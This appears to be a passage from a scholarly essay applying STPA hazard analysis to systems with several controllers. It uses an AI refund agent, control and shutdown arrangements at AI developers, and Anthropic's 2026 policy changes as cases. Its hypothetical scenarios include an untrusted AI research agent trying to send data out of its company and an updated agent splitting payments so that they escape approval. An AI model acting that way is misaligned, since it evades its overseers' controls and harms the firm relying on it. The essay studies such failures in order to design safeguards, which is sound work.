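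### Two safe decisions that are unsafe together

Suppose the retailer's refund limit is $50. The supervisor approves refunds above the limit. She also regularly checks the payments the agent makes without approval, so that she can suspend it if they look wrong. She stops these checks because the payments are too small to be worth her time. The operations team then raises the limit to $500 to shorten the approval queue, believing that she still checks the payments made without approval. Nobody tells her about the new limit, and she assumes the queue is shorter because it is a quiet week.

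Each decision is reasonable on its own. With a limit of $50, an unchecked mistake costs at most $50. With a limit of $500 and regular checks, the supervisor would notice the first bad payments and suspend the agent. Together, they let the agent make payments of up to $500 that nobody checks.

An analyst can describe this danger in ordinary STPA, because the context of a UCA can include what other controllers are doing. For example, the analyst can write, "The operations team raises the refund limit while the supervisor is not checking payments below it [H-1]." The analyst can write any unsafe combination this way. If giving command A and withholding command B are hazardous together, then giving A is hazardous in the context where nobody gives B. STPA therefore doesn't need a fifth type of UCA, and Baumgart and Punnekkat's objection that it considers one control action at a time is again an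 objection to premise 4. To write the UCA about the refund limit, the analyst has to realize that the limit's safety depends on the supervisor's checks.

The resulting constraint is also hard to follow. It would forbid the operations team to raise the limit while the supervisor isn't checking payments, but the team receives only weekly totals and complaints, which don't show whether she is checking. An analyst who started from the supervisor's side would instead require her to check payments whenever the limit is above $50, but she has no feedback on the limit. Either constraint would prevent the loss, but neither controller has the information to follow its own. The designers have to choose which controller is responsible and give it the missing feedback. An analyst who has written only one of the two UCAs may not notice this choice.

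### Counting the combinations

A more systematic approach is to list the combinations. The refund system's six control actions form 15 pairs. In each pair, the controllers may give both commands, only one, only the other, or neither, which makes 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to check. The operations team has both commands in one pair (setting the limit and editing the instructions), and the supervisor has both in another (approving refunds and suspending the agent). Leaving out these two pairs would reduce the count to 52, but it would miss the case of the two engineers on the operations team who each relied on the safeguard the other was removing.

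The order of the commands adds more questions. In the ten pairs without the suspension, neither command has a duration and either may come first, so there are two questions per pair. The suspension has a start and an end, and another command may come before or after each, so there are four questions for each of the five pairs that include it. That makes (10 × 2) + (5 × 4) = 40 questions about order, or 100 in all. None of the 100 covers whether the goods have come back.

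The limit and the missing checks appear in this list as the pair "the operations team changes the limit and the supervisor does not suspend the agent". An analyst will probably judge this pair hazardous if the agent is paying refunds the retailer does not owe. But that condition involves a third control action, "issue refund", and the list contains only pairs.

This is easy to fix for six actions, because controllers can give or withhold them in only 2^6 = 64 combinations, which take about as much effort to check as the pairs. For 21 actions, the pairs make 840 questions, while the full set has 2,097,152 combinations. Analysts of large systems will be tempted to stop at pairs, but Leveson and Thomas criticize older methods for assuming that engineers can examine interactions two at a time and then combine the results.

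### Conflicts, gaps, overlaps and mistaken beliefs

Controllers of the same process can endanger it in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| Problem | Definition | Example in the refund system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting commands | Controllers give commands that cannot all take effect | The operations team tells the agent to refund broken glasses without a return, and the supplier's update makes it insist on returns | A rule about whose command prevails |
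| Gap in responsibility | Safety requires a task that is nobody's job | Nobody has a duty to check payments below the limit | Give the task to a controller |
| Overlapping responsibility | Several controllers have the same task | If the operations team could also suspend the agent, it and the supervisor might each wait for the other | Decide who acts first, and who acts if they do not |
| Mistaken belief about another controller | A controller's process model is wrong about what another controller knows or does | The operations team believes that the supervisor is checking payments | Feedback from one controller to the other |

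The example of the raised limit combines a gap, since the checks were only ever a habit, with two mistaken beliefs that hid it. It involves no conflicting commands. Telling the operations team that the checks had stopped would have revealed the gap, but someone would still have had to take on the checks. Overlaps are different because designers often create them on purpose, as a backup.

Standard STPA already prompts analysts to consider most of these problems. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) gives a diagram of causes for the last step that includes conflicting commands and missing or wrong communication with another controller. Fleming and Leveson's six questions cover gaps and overlaps in responsibility. From these prompts, analysts learn what kinds of trouble to look for, but not which combinations of commands to examine. Three extensions of STPA are meant to identify those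 combinations.

### Comparing the analyses of separate systems

Carmakers often install several automated functions that different teams designed. Placke (2014), in *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, developed a way to check whether such functions interfere with each other. Engineers first carry out STPA through the step that identifies unsafe control actions, then use the results to find places where controllers may conflict. They can begin while the design is still a concept, even if the functions were developed separately.

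*Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015) demonstrates the method on driver assistance. Its example of possible interference involves three functions: Auto Hold, which keeps a stopped car from rolling; Engine Idle Stop, which switches the engine off at a standstill; and Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. All three can be active when a car stops in a queue, and when the traffic moves off, one function could call for acceleration while another holds the brakes. Placke reports that the first application found conflicts that would have kept the three systems in his case study from working together on the road.

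The method keeps the number of combinations down by not listing all of them. Placke and colleagues claim that it finds potentially unsafe scenarios efficiently and scales to large systems with many controllers. This claim is about effort, so the combinations that engineers skip could still be unsafe.

Comparing UCA tables can reveal some conflicts in the refund system but miss others. Suppose the retailer adds a fraud filter that freezes suspicious accounts. The unsafe control actions now include failing to pay an owed refund, in the agent's table, and failing to freeze an account that looks suspicious, in the filter's. Some customers will have both a suspicious account and a valid refund, so an analyst who puts the tables side by side can find the conflict without checking every pair. The raised limit is harder to catch because, unless someone has already written the supervisor's checks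 into the context of the limit, the operations team's table shows no danger and the analyst has nothing to compare.

### Asking how controllers coordinate

*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) starts from the relationship between decision-makers instead of their commands. When one controller's right decision depends on what another decides, safety depends partly on how well they coordinate, and Johnson found that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on this. His extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps for working out how poor coordination leads to unsafe control. It guides analysts with four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination.

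*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes that coordination in this sense is more than communication. If the retailer copied the supervisor into every message about the limit, she would know the figure, but she and the operations team would still not have agreed who checks the payments that no longer need approval.

The guidance gives the analyst a fixed set of prompts, so the work need not grow with every combination of commands. For instance, the refund system's four controllers form six pairs, and an analyst who considered all nine elements for each pair would have 54 prompts. Adding a command to one of the controllers would not change that number. The drawback is that the analyst still has to work out which commands are dangerous together.

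Johnson tested the method on plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil aircraft, and compared his findings with the official hazard analysis and safety requirements. He also extended CAST, an accident investigation method that uses the same control structures as STPA, and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire accident involving a Patriot missile during the invasion of Iraq. In both cases he reports insights or recommendations beyond those in the official documents. He calls the results promising and suggests that the extensions are useful, which is a more modest claim than completeness. The accident is the weaker test, because it is easier to find coordination problems when the investigator already knows that coordination failed.

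Pennington and colleagues later applied STPA-Coordination to a "loyal wingman", an unmanned aircraft that accompanies a crewed one, using a standard engineering modeling language. The modeling took 54 hours. They explain the pattern of hours across the steps partly by a growing need for creativity and knowledge of the system in the later ones. The nine elements therefore organize the analysis, but an expert still has to do it.

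### Listing what a team can do

Kopeikin's extension comes closest to a full list of combinations. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) first defines nine ways in which controllers collaborate, including sharing authority, transferring it, coordinating directly with each other, and keeping their understanding of the situation aligned. It then classifies 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use, though Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

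This control structure gives every controller a model of its collaborators as well as a model of the process. In the refund example, the diagram would include the operations team's belief about the supervisor before anyone looked for causes.

The analyst then looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each give the same two commands, there are 2^4 = 16 combinations, because each controller may or may not give each command. A separate table covers order, with eight entries such as "the first controller starts one action before the second controller ends the other". The analyst adds the context in which each combination would be hazardous.

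The analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe combination in a set order, starting with how the controllers might have arrived at it, then factors inside each controller, then factors in their collaboration, and finally other causes, such as faulty feedback. For the raised limit, the analyst would ask at the third stage whether the operations team and the supervisor have the same understanding of who checks what.

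Two controllers sharing two commands have 16 combinations, which is manageable, but three controllers sharing three commands have 2^9 = 512. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) handles this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the work. Abstraction here means treating several combinations as one until their differences matter. If the supervisor and the operations team could both suspend the agent and both change the limit, an analyst might first ask only whether anybody suspends it and whether anybody changes the limit, which reduces the 16 combinations to four. If nobody suspends a faulty agent, the team as a whole has left a gap, regardless of whose omission came first.

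Merging combinations into a single row can hide conflicts. The row "somebody suspends the agent and somebody changes the limit" stands for nine of the 16 combinations. In some of these, both controllers change the limit, perhaps to different amounts, and the merged row doesn't show that conflict. The analyst therefore has to know when to split a row again.

Kopeikin describes the procedure as systematic and designed to cover gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The rows of the unabridged table also provably include every combination, because every listed controller either gives each listed command or does not. This proof has the same limits as the one for the four types of UCA. Once the analyst merges rows, completeness also depends on merging only those that are equally safe.

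Kopeikin applied the method, which he calls STPA-Teaming, to crewed and unmanned aircraft working together. Others had already analyzed this system for hazards, but he found new causal factors. As with Thomas's evaluations of his formal scenarios, the new findings do not show how much the method misses. A second analysis of any system is also likely to find things that the first did not.

### Developer, deploying firm, user and regulator

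Authority over a commercial AI model is usually divided among several parties. The developer trains the model, ships updates, and can restrict or withdraw access. The deploying firm writes the instructions, connects the tools, and decides which of the model's actions need approval. Users set tasks within those limits. Regulators impose duties on the companies but don't command the model directly. In the refund system, the supplier is the developer, the retailer is the deploying firm, and the customers are the users, though they can only make requests.

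The developer and the deploying firm can both stop the agent and change how it behaves. Two parties sharing two commands produce the 16 combinations in Kopeikin's table. These include the case where neither party stops a faulty agent. For example, a retailer that deploys the agent may be waiting for the developer to confirm a fault in the model, while the developer assumes that the retailer will switch the agent off if it sees bad refunds. If customers and regulators could also give both commands, there would be 2^8 = 256 combinations. They normally cannot, which removes most of these combinations, but a regulator can order a company to act, and that order may contradict a contract.

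A gap seems most likely in testing. The supplier tests a new version of its model on many tasks, and the retailer tests its own instructions when it writes them. Unless a contract says otherwise, nobody has to test the old instructions with the new model, which is the combination that customers use. Both companies may run every test they are responsible for, and the system may still give customers the generous reading of the returns policy.

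The three extensions are harder to use here than in their demonstrations. Engineers who integrate a car's driver assistance can examine all the functions, but the retailer can't see the supplier's control structure, and the supplier doesn't know what each of its customers has told the model to do. An analyst can't rely on the prompts for AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* either, because they do not fully address systems without a single controller.

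Carlucci and colleagues found in their STECA that some tasks, such as pausing a model or reporting incidents to the regulator, have no named executor. It may be that nobody inside a real company has these jobs, which is a gap in responsibility that the company has to fill. Or someone may have them, but the company has not published the fact. In that case, a deploying firm or a regulator may plan as if nobody could order a pause, or send a warning to the wrong office. Disclosure would prevent these mistakes and reveal any job that nobody holds.

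A deploying firm can settle some of these questions without knowing how the developer works internally. The retailer's contract could require notice before each update, give the retailer time to test its instructions against the new version, and state who stops the agent when the two companies disagree about a fault. Each clause adds a command or a feedback path that the retailer's analyst can draw in a diagram, and the retailer can ask the supplier to check it.

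## Incentives, competition and culture in the control structure

Even if a contract obliges the retailer's model supplier to give notice before each update, the supplier may rush an update to get ahead of its rivals, though nobody commands it to hurry. An analyst who leaves out such pressures may produce a diagram that shows many duties people have good reasons to neglect.

### How STPA treats an organization

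Leveson and Thomas's handbook includes a chapter by Leveson on organizations. She treats the organization as the product that engineers are designing. Since the organization usually exists already, she begins the analysis by asking why it isn't meeting its goals. Her example is a company that makes complex engineered products and struggles to deliver them on time and within budget. She presents generic results because she can't publish what real companies told her.

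The analysts first interview managers, engineers and, if possible, customers, and promise them anonymity. In the example, interviewees say that contracts come with unrealistic budgets, that project managers skip reviews to stay on schedule, and that management rewards heroic rescues but not work that is right the first time. The analysts also ask what culture the company would need, turn the answers into principles, and derive requirements from those principles. One requirement is that the company reward project managers for getting quality right the first time, and another is that someone other than the project manager decide whether a project has passed a review.

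The analysts draw the control structure only after this. In it, each controller has responsibilities, the authority to carry them out, and accountability for the results. The analysts trace each requirement to the controllers who should meet it and note any weaknesses. They trace the requirement for quality and safety to project management, among other controllers, and find that the company rewards schedule and budget performance there more than quality and safety. They use STPA to look for causes only where the reason for a weakness is unclear.

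In this procedure, analysts learn about the misplaced reward from interviews and use the diagram to see who could change it. The four types of UCA help little in finding it, so their completeness doesn't ensure that the analysts have heard about every incentive. Leveson reports that STPA identifies an organization's risks much more effectively than brainstorming by experienced employees, but the chapter contains no figures to support this.

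The handbook doesn't specify where an incentive belongs in the control structure. Leveson tells leaders to design their organization's incentives, which makes an incentive something a controller issues. But she also lists competitive and financial pressure among the influences on people who make safety decisions, and this places incentives of this kind in those people's environment or in how they think.

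### One delayed shutdown, drawn four ways

A scenario from *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* shows how much the choice matters. Mylius's imaginary AI company has a research agent it doesn't fully trust. The developers who maintain the safeguards, called the Blue Team, can shut down the agent's deployment. Mylius lists four UCAs for this command:

- The team does not shut down the deployment when sensitive data is leaving the company.
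- The team shuts it down when no data has left.
- The team delays the shutdown after an attempt to send data out.
- The team keeps the deployment shut down for too long after dealing with the problem.

He develops the third into a scenario in which the team detects an attempt but delays the shutdown because of competitive or economic pressure to finish important research. He gives four causes. Business goals conflict with the security procedure. The team wrongly believes it can safely finish the task under closer monitoring. Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist. Decision-makers underestimate how much damage a leak would do compared with a delay.

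An analyst could put the pressure in any of four places:

| Place in the analysis | Example | New UCAs | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control action | Research leaders set a deadline, with a bonus for meeting it | Yes, for the research leaders | The leaders suspend the deadline when the team detects an attempt |
| Feedback | The team sees research progress every day but no estimate of what a leak would cost | None | The team receives estimates of the damage too |
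| Decision rule or beliefs | The team finishes urgent work before shutting anything down | None | The team shuts down first and investigates afterwards |
| Outside condition | A rival is about to release a similar model | None | The shutdown procedure works however strong the competition is |

If the pressure is a control action, the analyst asks the four questions about "set a research deadline". Not setting one exposes no data, so the first question produces nothing. The other three produce UCAs:

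- The leaders set a deadline that leaves no time for a shutdown.
- The leaders set the deadline before the Blue Team has estimated how long an investigation would take.
- The leaders keep the deadline in force after the team has detected an attempt.

These lead to constraints on the people who can remove the pressure. But research leaders are not among the 14 entities that Mylius lists for his control structure. They first appear in the loss scenario, as the people security staff cannot overrule. A later step of STPA has thus revealed a missing controller, as Leveson and Thomas expect. An analyst who adds the research leaders should also give them a command to overrule a shutdown, since the scenario involves someone overriding the shutdown procedure. That command has its own UCAs, such as overruling a shutdown while data is still leaving.

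Drawing the pressure as feedback adds no rows to the UCA table, because feedback is not a command. But it helps explain why the Blue Team gives its command late. Progress figures arrive every day, while the damage from a leak may not show for months. This fits the last of Mylius's four causes, underestimating the damage, but fits the others less well because the team already knows about the attempt.

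The third option places the pressure inside the Blue Team and covers the conflicting goals and the mistaken faith in closer monitoring. If the analyst stops at the obvious remedy, a written rule that the team must shut down the deployment first, the company may retrain the team and leave the bonus in place. Leveson warns against this when she tells leaders to fix the causes built into the system instead of looking for someone to blame, usually near the bottom of the organization.

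Treating competition as an outside condition changes the analysis little. Adding "a rival is about to release a similar model" to the context of the delayed shutdown doubles the number of contexts without changing whether the delay is unsafe in any of them, because the delay exposes data with or without a rival. Competition makes the delay more likely, but STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods. It does assume worst-case surroundings, so the analyst shouldn't rely on a shutdown procedure that works only when the company is well ahead of its rivals.

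The proof that the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) are exhaustive holds for all four drawings of the control structure, but only one drawing gives the research leaders any UCAs. An analyst should therefore draw an incentive as a control action if someone inside the system boundary sets it, then trace how it affects feedback and decisions lower in the structure. Anything that nobody inside the boundary sets remains an outside condition.

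The boundary also limits which incentives the analyst can find. Mylius covers only the period after deployment, so pressure to finish a model's training is out of scope. He cites two works with a wider scope. He credits Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with making the case for applying STPA to AI safety, and says Ayvali's *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2025) applies it to AI development more broadly. An analysis of development can include the managers who set training schedules and decide when a model is ready.

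### Influences that no controller issues

No single party directs the competition between companies. The handbook's introduction describes a similar problem in aviation. If each airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, even though no airline had ordered the congestion. The remedy is air traffic control, a controller with authority over all the airlines. In STAMP, the analyst can handle competition the same way, by widening the system boundary to include the competitors and asking who can constrain them all.

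Culture is harder to place in the control structure because it affects every controller. Leveson adopts a definition from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, in which safety culture is the values and assumptions under which people make safety-related decisions. Rules and policies rest on those values, and visible products such as hazard analyses rest on the rules. Leveson argues that changes to the rules and visible products are unlikely to last if the underlying values and assumptions stay the same.

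Leveson holds that top management sets the culture, which would make setting it a control action. Her example is Paul O'Neill, who announced on becoming head of the aluminium company Alcoa that his main goal was zero injuries. Alcoa became one of the safest companies in the world while its profits reached record levels. One success doesn't show that chief executives can usually do this, and Leveson also traces culture to history and markets. Commercial pressure favoured safety at William Boeing's company, which had to make flying safer to sell aircraft because only 20 percent of Americans were willing to fly in 1955.

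The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had backup units, but a single cause could disable them together. Culture can likewise cause several people to fail together. Leveson describes a "culture of denial", in which managers want only good news and so hear nothing else. In Mylius's company, such a culture could lead the Blue Team to postpone a shutdown, the human auditor to approve doubtful code, and whoever tests the auditor to set easy tests. The UCA table lists these people's commands in separate rows, and in each row the other people appear to be backups.

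Incentives, competition and culture are the best argument for methods that can show an influence without a controller. An AcciMap, a type of diagram developed by Jens Rasmussen, arranges the causes of an accident in levels, from government at the top to physical events at the bottom. An arrow means that one thing contributed to another, so competition can have its own box, with arrows to a regulator, a company and its staff. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) can connect several loosened controls to one pressure, as it did in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a coding agent. System dynamics models quantities that affect each other over time, so it could show overdue work leading to shortcuts that create more overdue work.

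The handbook's nearest thing to a reply from Leveson is that such influences need a model of how accidents happen. She makes this point about warning signs. Other researchers have proposed short lists of social and managerial factors that might precede accidents, and she objects that without a model such lists are very incomplete. They include what many organizations have in common and may omit what matters most in a particular one. The same objection applies to a box labelled "competition", since an arrow from it doesn't show who must do what. Leveson also doesn't treat system dynamics as a rival to STAMP, and *Engineering a Safer World* introduces system dynamics in an appendix.

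Her reply is stronger on how to address pressures than on how to find them. STPA can turn a named pressure into a duty for a particular person, which an AcciMap doesn't do by itself. But STPA's four questions don't prompt the analyst to look for government and other outside influences, which an AcciMap has a place for before anyone has thought of them, or to ask what several activities have in common, which FRAM requires.

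### Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026

Mylius's scenario is invented, but in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, openly included its competitors in its rules about when to pause. The company has published a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk since 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

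Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. For models it calls highly capable, which roughly means able to double the pace of AI progress, the company must delay development and deployment in two cases:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
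- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The policy's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." A critic in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reads the earlier policy as unconditional and calls the change "massive". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not oblige it to do so.

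Each of the four representations shows something about this event. Competition existed before the revision, and an analyst who treated it as an outside condition and assumed the worst about it would have asked whether the promise to pause could hold in a close race.

The revision then made Anthropic's duty to delay depend on two conditions about its competitors, neither of which was part of the original commitment. Each condition may hold, fail to hold or be unknown, which gives nine contexts in which Anthropic cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must delay in the five where at least one condition holds. It has no such duty in the other four, three of which include an unknown. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies and will have to use its best judgment. In STPA's terms, the controller needs feedback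 that its competitors have little reason to provide, and it may have no duty to delay when that feedback is missing.

Drawing the incentive as a control action matches the event most closely. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governance body. "Revise the policy" is therefore a control action on the people who decide on delays. An analyst who drew only "delay development" as a control action would have examined how staff might break the rule, but not how the board might change it.

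Anthropic's argument also describes the kind of conflict that Thomas's check is designed to catch. If the company pauses alone, less careful developers take the lead, but if it continues, it may train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Neither choice is safe, so something outside the company has to change. The policy similarly concludes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers.

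But the claim that it is hazardous for one company to pause alone comes from Anthropic, which would lose business by pausing and wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence induces others to race. If so, Anthropic's releases put pressure on its rivals just as theirs put pressure on Anthropic, so competition is not an outside condition like the weather around a nuclear plant.

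On November 30, 2026, the company announced a pause anyway. News reports differ on what it covers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay.

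The pause shows that a company can delay without being required to, even under commercial pressure. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier. But an analyst can't treat a voluntary pause as a constraint, because the company under pressure also decides when the pause ends. The corresponding UCA is that Anthropic resumes training before the safeguards are ready. Amodei has said he could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

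Amodei also called for federal legislation because he thinks only law can ensure that companies comply widely. UA.News reports that under his proposal a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. That would give the competing developers a common controller, much as airlines have air traffic control. The analyst could then ask the four questions about the regulator's ban, including whether it might come too late or end too soon.

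## Control structures that change after the analysis

Suppose the retailer's diagram of the refund system was accurate when the analyst drew it, and included the supplier and every command. Then the supplier ships a new model, the operations team connects a new tool, the supervisor hands part of her job to the agent, and people check the agent less as they get used to it. Premise 2, that the control structure is complete, may no longer hold.

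Leveson and Thomas write that, in theory, a system should have no accidents if its engineers have controlled every hazard and nothing changes. In practice, neither condition usually holds, and most accidents happen after some kind of change.

### Four kinds of change

A model update changes the agent's behavior but not the diagram. The old UCAs stay valid, because each one describes a command and the actual conditions that make it unsafe. Paying a refund that the retailer does not owe is just as unsafe with the new model. But the loss scenarios may be out of date, and so may the tests the team used to check that it had dealt with them. Suppose the refund limit is $50 and the new model tends to split payments, so that it pays a $120 refund as three payments of $40, none of which needs the supervisor's approval. The table already contains the mistaken refund, but the safeguard against it no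 longer works, and no scenario covers split payments.

*From Silos to Systems* suggests where analysts can record such changes once somebody has noticed them. A change in a model's output can go into the control actions, a change in its internal representation into a process model, and a change in how people evaluate it into the feedback to its developers.

Giving an agent a new tool leaves gaps in an existing analysis. Suppose the operations team lets the agent issue store vouchers to customers who prefer them to refunds. The system now has seven control actions and 28 questions, four of which nobody has answered. The new command also affects the analysis of refunds. The engineers had marked paying a refund as safe in only one of 16 contexts. Vouchers add a fifth yes-or-no condition, whether the customer has already received one for this order, which makes 32 contexts. The one safe context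 splits in two, and in one of these the retailer pays twice, so the engineers' answer, which was correct before the change, is now wrong. They must also reword H-1, because it mentions only money.

Removing a tool makes its UCAs irrelevant, which is harmless unless the tool was a safeguard. If the operations team removes the suspend button, "the supervisor does not suspend the agent" becomes a permanent condition rather than a mistake she might make.

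Authority can also move from one controller to another. When the queue gets long, the supervisor might let the agent approve its own large refunds. The UCA in which she approves a refund that the retailer does not owe then applies to the agent instead, with the same command, context and hazard. An analyst can make the table look complete again by changing the controller's name, but the retailer has lost most of the protection, which came from the supervisor's ability to disagree with the agent. If the agent pays a refund because it has misread the returns policy, it will probably approve the refund for the same reason. The old table also lacks the command to delegate, which has its own UCAs. The supervisor might delegate before anyone has tested the agent's approvals, or forget to take the task back after the busy period.

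The diagram and the table don't change when a control weakens in use. The supervisor still receives the queue and presses "approve", but after six months in which nearly every request was correct, she has stopped opening the orders. Every UCA is still valid as written, and the analyst may even have written the scenario in which she approves refunds without reading them. But her approval no longer stops bad refunds, and the operations team doesn't know. Other people who check the agent may be getting less careful at the same time, as in one of the patterns from the FRAM analysis of the coding agent.

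### Planned changes and warning signs

Leveson and Thomas describe major accidents as the end of a slow drift towards higher risk, in which people relax controls because goals conflict and the danger seems smaller. After a period with few losses, people think the risk has fallen even though the system is no safer. Under pressure, they begin to break their own rules and argue that safety won't suffer.

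The handbook relies on a management of change policy, under which someone evaluates the safety of every planned change. At the retailer this would cover the voucher tool, a formal decision to delegate approvals, and any update the supplier announces. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that organizations often skip these procedures and suffer avoidable losses as a result. They want someone to be responsible for enforcing the policy and finding out why people skip it, since the procedure may be too slow or difficult.

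Unplanned changes need a different approach because nobody submits them for review. For these, the handbook uses leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident. Leveson criticises general lists of indicators, and she and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on. Each important assumption then gets a signal that warns when it is failing. The idea comes from a planning method that the research organization RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* sets out the engineering version.

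One of the handbook's cases closely resembles a model update. In the 1970s, engineers at a chemical company determined that a catalyst was inert, so they ruled it out as a cause of accidents. Its composition and manufacture changed over the following decades, but its name on the diagram stayed the same. Two of the company's plants had explosions related to the catalyst, yet the designers of a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. An indicator tied to the assumption should have prompted a review after the first explosion.

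The handbook's main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. It must work for aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that each could fly at up to 600. If faster aircraft enter service, engineers have to revisit every calculation that depends on that assumption.

Other assumptions concern people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots received conflicting instructions from TCAS and from air traffic control. Safety had depended on two air traffic controllers being on duty, on pilots following TCAS in a conflict, and on the airline training them to do so. But the control centre had for some time been operating at night without two controllers on duty, the airline's training had long departed from what was assumed, and nobody had checked whether pilots were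 following TCAS. A control structure drawn from the official procedures would not have shown any of this.

For each indicator, Leveson and Thomas recommend recording the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. Two indicators for the refund system might look like this, with placeholder figures.

| | For a model update | For weakened approval |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent applies the returns policy as it did when the operations team tested it | The supervisor compares each large refund with the order and warehouse records before approving it |
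| How to check | Run 200 past cases with known answers through the agent | An auditor adds ten refunds that the retailer does not owe to the queue and counts how many she approves; the payment system blocks all ten |
| When to check | When the supplier announces an update, and every night in case one arrives unannounced | Every week, at times she cannot predict |
| What to do | Return to the old model, or suspend the agent while staff process refunds by hand | Have a second person check large refunds while the auditor finds out why she stopped reading |

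The handbook calls an event that triggers a check, such as an announced update, a signpost. It also describes shaping actions, which keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. A contract that forbids unannounced updates is a shaping action, and the plan to return to the old model is a hedging action. Leveson and Thomas want such plans ready in advance because people tend to explain away a warning that conflicts with their other goals. They also suggest that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, which is why the table uses an auditor.

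Both indicators can miss problems. If the new model mishandles one refund in 100, a random set of 200 cases has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one mishandled refund. If it mishandles one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 18 percent. In the first week, the planted refunds will expose a supervisor who approves everything, but a partial decline is harder to detect. Suppose the auditor raises the alarm when the supervisor approves three or more of the ten planted refunds. If she normally misses one bad refund in 20, false alarms will occur in about 1 percent of weeks. If she slips to missing one in five, the auditor will raise the alarm in only about a third of weeks.

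An STPA produces far more assumptions than anyone could monitor this closely. Leveson and Thomas reply that good design can enforce many of them and that signposts limit how often the rest need checking. They add that Leveson wrote the TCAS specification, including its assumptions, alone in her spare time over a few months. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (2026) makes assumptions the main product of the analysis. Its four steps are to list the stakeholders, model how they interact, list the assumptions that could contribute to deaths, and monitor those assumptions throughout the system's life. A demonstration on the British road network tested whether the method was feasible, but not how many failing assumptions the monitoring would catch.

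### Whether repeating the analysis is enough

A simpler reply is to repeat the STPA whenever the system changes, though how practical this is depends on how long an analysis takes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work. At that pace, a retailer whose supplier shipped a new model every two months would receive two updates before the analysis was finished.

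The rules at the top of a control structure can change quickly too. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 later that year. If the company issued every version in between, it revised the policy four times in at most ten months, an average of at least once every two and a half months. At that rate, an analysis as long as Google's would have spanned two revisions. Some revisions may have been too small to affect any UCA, but someone would have had to read each one to find out.

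However, the five months were for a first analysis, and an update should take less time. Mylius argues that much of an STPA is reusable, and that the control structure makes it easier to see which control actions a change affects. Leveson and Thomas say they designed STPA to keep the cost of evaluating changes low, by linking each hazard to its causes and to the design features that prevent them. Without such links, they warn, reanalysis may be so expensive that people skip it. *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) reports that, with older methods, engineers in industry still trace the links by hand, so they have to review every fault tree and every table of component failures after each modification.

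With good links, the retailer could handle the voucher tool fairly quickly. The analyst would answer the four questions about issuing a voucher and review the eight about issuing and approving refunds, since a voucher can make either of those unsafe. The other 16 of the 28 questions would need only a brief look to confirm that vouchers don't affect them.

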